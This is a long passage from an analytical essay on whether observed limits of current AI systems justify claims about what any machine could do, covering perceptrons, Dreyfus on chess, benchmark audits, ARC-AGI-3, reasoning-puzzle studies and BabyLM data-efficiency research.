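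In the discussion below that essay, a critic replied that some properties are rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing, so counting is still some evidence. The essayist agreed, but gave it less weight the further the count is from how developers train AI. The essayist's example was that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet it was not hard for a selection process to make legs common.

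Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that if a single possible design can do X, then it is false that no AI can do X, however unlikely anyone is to find that design. This is correct, but we would still need a reason to think that such a design exists, and the large number of possible designs is not reason enough.

### Shared designs and narrower generalizations

Yudkowsky's post also makes an argument that does not depend on counting. ATP synthase, a molecular machine inside cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Evolution strongly conserves genes that many other genes depend on, because a mutation in such a gene tends to break all the others. AI designs need not share any such inheritance. He writes that two of them "might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia". If so, AI systems do not form a natural class in the way that humans do, and a finding about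 some of them gives us little reason to expect the same of the rest.

In the comments, Phil Goetz accepted that the space of possible minds is very large but called the argument from ATP synthase invalid. He said the molecule is a building block, like a Lego brick, that life has used to make very different things. Practically every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't mean *Hamlet* has more in common with an English restaurant menu than with a play in another language. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that evolution locks parts in place when other parts rely on them, and that AI designers don't have to work under that constraint.

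Goetz seems right about the petunia, since one shared molecule says little about how alike two organisms are. The reply still supports the more modest point that nothing forces every possible AI to have the same design. Another comment objected that Yudkowsky ignored convergence, the possibility that very different minds would come to share certain features as they grew more intelligent. A requirement that the task itself imposed on anything performing it would be the sort of known cause that supports a generalization about all possible AI. But someone would have to identify the requirement and show that no machine could meet it.

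Existing AI systems, unlike possible ones, have a lot in common because developers reuse what works, so narrower generalizations about them are reasonable. If a model can't do X, another copy of it almost certainly can't either, apart from chance variation in its answers, because both have the same weights. The next model with the same design and similar training will probably share many of its weaknesses, though the developers may have tried to remove some. Gyges points out that a civil engineer can know whether a particular bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. Similarly, researchers can know roughly what the next training run will produce without surveying all possible minds.

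If we know what causes a limit, we can also generalize it to systems that nobody has built. For example, a language model cannot remember tomorrow what a user taught it today if its weights stay fixed in use and it has no other lasting store of information. This is true of every possible system that fits that description, but not of one that changes its weights in use or keeps notes.

For many practical purposes, a narrow generalization is enough. A school deciding whether to let an AI system mark essays this year should look at how existing systems fail, and does not need to consider machines that might exist in a century.

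### Why two leading sceptics do not rely on observed failures

Landgrebe and Smith believe on mathematical grounds that AGI is impossible, but they do not think that the failures of current AI prove it. Their paper reviews problems with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real software problems, and the best reported scores were near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the solutions had been in the training data.

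SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark designed to limit this problem. Leading models scored only about 23% on it when it first appeared. Landgrebe and Smith caution that its longer, harder tasks account for some of the difference.

They then write that none of this supports their own thesis, because the thesis is "modal and universal" (it is about what no machine could ever do), while benchmark failures are "contingent and particular". They conclude that the audits substantially weaken the empirical case that current AI has general intelligence, but are not an empirical case against the possibility of a machine having it.

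The audit also found that some of the flawed tests rejected solutions that worked, so the model may have solved some of the problems it was recorded as failing. Before anyone extends a limit of current AI to all possible AI, they need to check that current AI really has it.

Landgrebe and Smith do not always keep to their distinction. Later in the same discussion, they predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen material will provide evidence that machines will not become intelligent, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. They consider this "already obvious" from existing tests of reasoning models. Such tests would be better evidence than a benchmark whose answers have leaked, and poor results could reveal a serious weakness in the systems tested, but those results would also be contingent facts about particular systems.

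## How have past claims about what machines cannot do turned out?

People have made claims about what machines cannot do for as long as computers have existed, and some of these claims are now old enough to check. We need their original wording, because retellings often turn a careful statement into a claim that machines will never do something.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

One famous case is the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. Rosenblatt's training rule changes the weights a little after each mistake, and it is certain to find weights that give the right output for every input if such weights exist. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert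 studied tasks for which no such weights exist.

The smallest such task is exclusive-or. The machine must output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 if both are on or both are off. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, and count an input as 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The four possible cases give four conditions:

- Both inputs are off. The total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ ≥ 0.
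- Only the first input is on. The output must be 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Only the second input is on. The output must be 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Both inputs are on. The output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights meets all the conditions, so training cannot find one.

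A second layer removes the problem. Let one unit compute OR by adding the two inputs and using a threshold of 0.5, and let another compute AND by adding the same inputs and using a threshold of 1.5. A third unit subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's and uses a threshold of 0.5:

| First input | Second input | OR | AND | OR minus AND | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
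| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems went beyond this example to cover perceptrons that weigh the outputs of fixed detectors, each of which takes input from some of the points in an image. They proved that such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector takes input from all the points. Exclusive-or is the same task with two points. They also proved that if each detector can take input from only a limited number of points, then on a large enough image the perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece.

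None of this was proved for networks with several trainable layers. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layers of threshold units could compute any logical function, but nobody had a good way to train them. The perceptron rule works because each weight feeds directly into the output, so it is clear which way to change it after a mistake. In a layered network, the rule gives no way to tell which of the middle units caused the mistake. Minsky and Papert guessed that studying layered networks would lead nowhere. They called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

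Many readers drew a much stronger conclusion, that neural networks in general were a dead end. Work on them declined in the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much of the decline the book caused.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train the middle layers. Their method, backpropagation, replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The algorithm measures the error in the network's answer, then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Others, including Paul Werbos in the 1970s, had already described the idea, but the 1986 work persuaded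 many researchers that it was useful. In a longer account published the same year, the three reported networks that had learned exclusive-or and the odd-or-even task.

Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find working weights. Minsky and Papert stressed this in the 1988 edition of their book, and doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. It did, and developers now use backpropagation to train large language models.

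Later theorems showed that a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like, provided the layer is big enough. Landgrebe and Smith accept these theorems but point out that they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Minsky and Papert had worried about the same problem. For many tasks, backpropagation does find suitable weights in practice, though there is no general proof that it will.

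The 1969 theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but the guess about layered networks was wrong. That guess was based on the lack of a method for training them.

### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) compared such predictions with the results. In 1960, the chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

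In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", with the world championship supposedly two years away. He based this on Newell, Shaw and Simon's own description of the existing programs as mediocre. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The loss did not refute his sentence, which was about the programs of 1965, though in a popular version of the story he had claimed that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. The futurist Alvin Toffler also read the sentence as a prediction, and Dreyfus correctly replied that it was an accurate report of the state of the art.

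His 1972 book is more open to refutation. He wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. In his view, a chess master first sees which part of the board matters and then counts out moves, whereas a program can only count. He thought that chess, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition all depended on human abilities of this kind, which he called "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques".

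In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon's date was thirty years too early, but Dreyfus was also wrong that chess programs were near their limit. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so a defender of Dreyfus can reply that it won by counting through positions. That reply does not work for AlphaZero, a program running on digital hardware that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero learned which positions were promising by playing against itself, and it beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

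Dreyfus's claim is partly defensible because it covered only "presently conceivable techniques". The techniques he knew mostly applied explicit rules to separate facts, while the programs that later mastered pattern recognition and translation mostly learned from examples. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that such tasks might need a machine that worked with patterns and "vague similarities". Dreyfus took this to mean something entirely different from a digital computer. Today's neural networks work with patterns and similarities, but they are programs running on digital computers.

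He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. Like Searle, he objected to a particular way of building a mind, not to mechanism itself.

Dreyfus was wrong to infer from slow progress that a limit was near. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger made this point in his preface to the book, writing that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers rather than a normal part of solving hard problems. Dreyfus also had philosophical arguments, but he told readers who would accept empirical evidence to look at the predictions and the results. Those results came from about fifteen years of work, most of it on one approach.

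### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to over 60% in six months

A more recent limit lasted only a few months. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, that test whether a system can handle puzzles it has not seen before. The first two versions used static puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, requires an AI agent to adapt to new interactive environments as it goes. The agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. This ability is close to what people mean when they say AI cannot learn from experience.

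People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after the foundation rescored it in April. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. It sends the state of the game to the model, returns the model's moves, and determines what the model can retain from one step to the next. With the Standard harness, a model retains only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses the record of a long game so that the model can keep using it.

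The two scores come from the same model on the same day, so the difference between them does not measure progress over time. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

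So a large part of the remaining failure on the Standard harness had to do with memory. OpenAI had noticed something similar with Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level. Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, and a common harness is the fairer way to compare companies. But if we want to know whether a limit is inherent to AI, it matters that the same model can fail with one arrangement of memory and succeed with another.

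OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, since it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A later report from a small technology site, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), says that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a provider adapter, and that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%. These figures come from different test conditions, so they do not extend the Standard series.

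In March, the best AI systems failed at almost all of these games, but anyone who concluded that such systems could not learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong by September.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple published what became the most widely discussed recent evidence of a limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

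- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
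- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

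The AI researcher Alex Lawsen (2025) objected to the design of these tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the researchers had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers strained the limits on how much a model could write. When he asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote correct ones, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

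Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper. They dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, and pointed out that most failures came much earlier. Models mostly failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255, well before the models reached the limit on output length. Lawsen's own corrected estimate puts that limit at 12 or 13 disks, so he had to suggest that the models were stopping early for other reasons. Shojaee and colleagues also defended their ban on writing code, comparing it to a teacher who makes students work out integrals by hand to check that they understand them.

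An independent replication partly supported each side. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

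Later systems went much further. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time, and the million or so moves for twenty disks practically never. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a way to avoid this build-up of errors in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For every move, separate copies of a model, given only the current position, voted until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If a single vote is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). With *p* at 99% and a lead of four votes, an error occurs about once in 96 million moves. Their system made over a million moves without a mistake, using fairly small models.

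Voting among a model's answers helps only when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a few hard steps in Checkers Jumping where a model gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, so more votes made that answer more likely to win. At these steps, they had the model look eight moves ahead and compared the overlapping forecasts. OpenAI's o4-mini then solved the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. Different models got stuck on different steps, which suggests that the difficulty came from each model rather than from the puzzle.

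A sceptic can fairly answer that people did a lot of the work, since the researchers in both studies decided how to divide up the task, and Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the strategy. The results are good evidence that language models can carry out a long procedure reliably, but not that they can discover one. There is some evidence that newer models need less help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a plain GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems in its tests.

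The Apple paper's strongest conclusion was that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which falls short of claiming that machines cannot reason. The paper acknowledged that its puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, but "current approaches" still covers far more than the handful of models it tested. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, critics of AI treated the findings as conclusive evidence that reasoning models do not really reason. That is a stronger claim than the paper made, just as readers of *Perceptrons* had claimed more than the book did.

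### Why the scores can mislead

The record so far supports the people who expected machines to overcome their supposed limits, but some of the evidence is weak because a model may have seen a test's answers during training. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of this as well as faulty tests, so the benchmark could overstate some models' abilities and understate others'.

Landgrebe and Smith collect further examples. In one study, researchers removed a wrong answer from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing words. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. Researchers who reviewed 55 studies concluded that no existing method reliably detects whether a model was trained on test questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested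 many versions of a model and published only the best result.

Landgrebe and Smith attribute many of these failures to Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. ARC-AGI-3 is less exposed to leaked answers, because ARC Prize scores models on games it does not publish. But developers can still practise on similar games, and after March they had a strong reason to. Some of the rise to 62.7% may reflect skill at this kind of game more than a general ability to learn new things.

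We also remember past claims selectively. People retell the story of Dreyfus losing to a chess program because it is funny, but hardly anyone repeats the correct points in his book, that Simon's ten-year forecast had failed and that fluent machine translation was still far off.

A deeper problem with counting up the failures is that time can refute a claim that machines will never do X but cannot confirm it. If someone builds a machine that does X, the claim is refuted. If nobody does, the claim remains open unless someone can prove it. The "never" claims that time has settled would therefore all be failures, even if 99% of all such claims were true. Conversely, no failure can refute a claim that machines will do X *some day*. Only claims with dates, such as Simon's, can turn out either way as the years pass.

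### The optimists' version of the mistake

Optimists have overgeneralized at least as badly. In the same talk in 1957, Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist, praised a program for finding a new proof of a theorem about triangles, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof dated from about AD 300. In 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that machines could play chess at championship level, nearly thirty years before one beat the world champion.

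The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at any single task is a step towards general intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, played better chess than any human but could do nothing else. Mitchell takes the point from Dreyfus, and quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

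In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why the mistake is natural. When a person performs a task well, we can usually infer that they are competent at related things. Someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody eats one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption without any of this related knowledge.

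Current language models can answer Brooks's questions about frisbees, so his example is out of date, and success across many tasks is better evidence of general ability than success at chess. But his warning still applies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models that wrote a correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in Lawsen's test, but it could not reliably write out the moves for eight disks in Apple's. A student who could write the program could almost certainly write out the moves with enough patience. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not establish general intelligence either, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

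### How much the failed claims prove

In these cases the observed failure was usually real. Early chess programs did play badly, nobody could train layered networks well in 1969, and the best model did score 0.50% in March 2026. But the conclusions people drew about later machines were false. So the argument "no machine has done X, therefore no machine can" has repeatedly led from true premises to a false conclusion.

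Concluding that machines will overcome every limit would also be generalizing from a selected sample. The limits that machines have overcome are mostly ones that engineers thought worth attacking, with clear rules and a way of keeping score. Chess and ARC-AGI-3 both have these features. Growing up over fifteen years among other people does not, so success at games is only weak evidence about whether a machine could learn that way.

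Some limits of a particular design are permanent. No single-layer perceptron can compute exclusive-or from its two inputs alone, however long it is trained. Researchers overcame this limit by adding another layer, which made a different kind of machine. Anyone who claims that no possible AI could learn in some way that humans do therefore has to explain why no change of design would overcome the obstacle.

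## How does human learning differ from that of current AI?

So far we have only assumed that people and current AI systems learn differently. The easiest difference to measure is how much language they learn from.

### 100 million words and 15 trillion tokens

A child in the United States typically hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3, a large language model released in 2024, on as many as 15 trillion tokens. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares these figures, which differ by a factor of about 150,000.

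A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and predicts. A common word is usually one token, but a rare one may take several. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), 10 million words came to roughly 13 million tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens is about 11.5 trillion words, and the ratio of the model's words to the child's falls to about 115,000. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years would need about 1.5 million years to hear 11.5 trillion.

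Researchers often give the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and their figures disagree. A ratio of 115,000 or 150,000 is a little over five orders. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on a competition held in 2023, puts the gap at three or four orders. That was about right for older models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on around 300 billion tokens in 2020. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) repeats that range, but the figures it gives for Llama 3 and a 13-year-old make the gap five orders. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million words for a young child and 1 to 10 trillion for a modern model, a gap of four to six orders.

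Even the correct ratio shows only how much text Meta chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs to learn English. Llama 3's training text was in dozens of languages, and about 17% of it was computer code. The model also learned much law and chemistry that few 13-year-olds know. Researchers have to train models on less text to find out how much a model needs to learn what children learn.

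### What children receive besides words

Words are also only a small part of what a child takes in. If each of the million or so nerve fibres behind each eye carried ten bits a second, a rate chosen purely for illustration, a child's eyes would send the brain about 160 terabytes over four years, at 12 waking hours a day. Llama 3's training text comes to about 60 terabytes, at about four bytes a token, so by this measure the four-year-old has received more data than the model.

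But most of what the eyes send to the brain is nearly the same from one second to the next, and seeing a kitchen doesn't teach anyone where the verb goes in a question. Children who are born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason children need so few words to learn a language.

Children also act and get a response. A child who asks for the ball and is handed a cup finds out at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in pre-training only observes language, as Wilcox and colleagues point out. The model does have one advantage, because its text is already divided into units, while an infant has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

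Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) note in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that no animal starts life with a randomly connected nervous system. Animals inherit a structure that affects what they can learn and how fast. A language model normally starts with random weights, so on this view its training has to supply some of what humans inherit through evolution as well as what they learn in childhood.

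Evolution can't have supplied the missing text, however. The human genome contains no English, and its roughly three billion base pairs would fit in less than a gigabyte. But evolution could have supplied a brain that learns well from little data. In that case, a child's advantage comes partly from the brain's design, and engineers would need to find out whether a better design would help a machine in the same way.

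### Training models on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The organisers provide a collection of text, but entrants may use their own instead. About 29% of the 2025 Strict collection was transcribed conversations with children, and most of the rest was children's stories, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

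The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Models do well on this test with very little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on at most 100 million words matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. Nearly all of that extra text seems unnecessary for the ordinary grammar in BLiMP.

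Other abilities were harder to learn from so little text. All the models in the third challenge did worse than people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, they scored a few points better than guessing. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a study of whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. In that study, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

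They also lacked robust *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, yet young children often grasp a new game from one or two demonstrations.

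The third challenge also tested whether pictures and interaction would help. In the Multimodal track, models trained on captioned images as well as text. In the Interaction track, they could learn from a "teacher" model. The winning entry had a student model write the ending of a story, which a Llama model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. The student trained on those scores as rewards. The table compares the average language-task scores of each track's best new entry and the best baseline, a model the organisers trained for comparison.

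| Track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (100 million words) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small (10 million words) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Multimodal | 49.0 | 55.8 |

No entry in the Strict track beat the baseline, which used the previous year's winning design. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no Interaction entry beat the Strict entries, and that no Multimodal entry, which could use pictures as well as text, beat the baselines. The organisers have since merged the Interaction and Multimodal tracks into the Strict ones.

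This is weak evidence about what children get from seeing and talking. Only one team entered the Multimodal track in 2025, and the way the organisers supplied the images may have held models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for two years of handling objects such as cups and spoons.

The fourth challenge adds Dutch and Chinese, and its workshop is due to meet in Budapest in late October 2026. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate Chinese contest, now finished, which drew entries from 18 teams and scored them separately for language understanding, similarity to human language processing, and knowledge of Chinese characters. The fifth-placed system scored about 59 out of 100 for both understanding and characters but only 33 for similarity to human processing. The winner of the similarity track scored 34.

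Gülbahar and colleagues improved results without extra data by changing the model's design. When an ordinary model is trained on only 10 million words, making it larger helps up to a point. Beyond that, it fits its training text more closely but does worse on tests. They made a small model pass its input through the same block of processing 16 times, which adds computation without adding many weights. Its average score was 46.2, slightly above the 45.1 of the best ordinary model.

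### Is this how children learn grammar?

The BabyLM results are relevant to an old dispute in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are compatible with many different grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. If a model without such constraints learned the same grammar from the same amount of language, that would show that a learner doesn't need them.

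*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a critical review, concludes that no model has yet done this. The best BLiMP scores it found were 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people reached 96%.

The models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. For example, to turn "The girl who is singing is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and say "Is the girl who is singing happy?" A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the girl who singing is happy?" In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, small models did not reliably follow the correct rule. On one test of forming questions, increasing the training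 data from 10 million to 50 million words made no difference.

Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the training is much like childhood. Under the current rules, a model may go through its text ten times, so a Strict entry can process a billion words, about 130 years of listening at a child's rate. One winning model's training text included no speech addressed to children. In one comparison, models trained on conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. This suggests that, if such speech helps children, they use something in it that the models do not use.

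The organisers defend repeated passes by arguing that people also remember what they have heard and can learn from it again. That is reasonable, but nobody remembers every sentence from their childhood word for word.

Bazin and colleagues say the shortfall means only that work with current models has not shown that syntax can be learned without inborn linguistic constraints, not that such learning is impossible. Wilcox and colleagues, who include several BabyLM organisers, think the models have learned robust generalizations, but they agree that the training methods are often unlike anything in a child's mind.

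### Models trained on what one child hears

BabyLM entrants all use a mixture of texts from many sources. Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts of recordings from cameras that young children wore at home between the ages of 6 and 36 months. They trained a separate model on the transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, then trained others on transcripts from several families combined. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and about 725,000 tokens, and the total was 2.8 million.

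The table gives average results for a small version of GPT-2, one of the designs tested. In each test, the model chooses between two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Properties of concepts | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 142,094 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| One family (largest) | 725,600 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

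The models' grammar clearly improved with more text. Their scores barely changed on the test of concepts, which measures, for example, whether a model can infer that a new kind of animal has the properties of animals in general. Their scores on world knowledge stayed at the level of guessing. In a separate test of word meanings, the correlation between the models' similarity judgements and people's rose from about 0.05 to 0.15, which is still very low.

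These models had far less language than a three-year-old, so the comparison is harsh. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears 2.8 million in four to five months. When Feng and colleagues trained models on 10 to 200 million words of simple conversations written by GPT-4, scores rose on all four tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world, and that children may get some of what is missing from books and trips out. Parents also have no reason to mention many things that children learn from experience, such as that a dropped spoon falls.

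Even when families talked similar amounts, the models trained on their transcripts sometimes differed in score by several points. The transcripts that led to higher scores tended to have, among other features, stronger links between neighbouring words and more varied sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the words that were hard for the models were also hard for children. Parents had filled in checklists of the words their children could say, and the researchers used these to estimate the age at which half of children would say each word. The models' difficulty in predicting a word was somewhat related to that age, but no model predicted the age better than a simple count of how often the word occurred.

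### Observation, action and the choice between them

The cognitive scientist Dupoux and the AI researchers LeCun and Malik consider how children learn as well as how much they hear. They claim that AI models "learn essentially *nothing*" once deployed.

They start by separating two kinds of learning. The first, which they call System A, is learning by observation. At six months, infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as people's. By nine months, they specialize in human faces and have lost much of this ability with monkeys, simply through what they have seen. Pre-training a language model is also System A learning, since the model finds patterns in a stream of examples. Such a learner can absorb a great deal, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has trouble telling a cause from a coincidence.

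System B is learning by action. Infants don't begin to walk by copying adults. They roll, crawl and fall over until they can manage a few steps. The equivalent in AI is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. It looks for the way of choosing actions that gives the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually takes a huge number of attempts.

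In a child, learning by watching and learning by acting support each other. She learns what to expect from objects by watching them, so she has fewer actions to try. When she picks things up or turns her head, she gets more useful things to watch. Imitation needs both kinds of learning, since a child who copies her father's way of opening a jar has to watch what he does, work out the equivalent movements for much smaller hands, try them, and look again when they fail.

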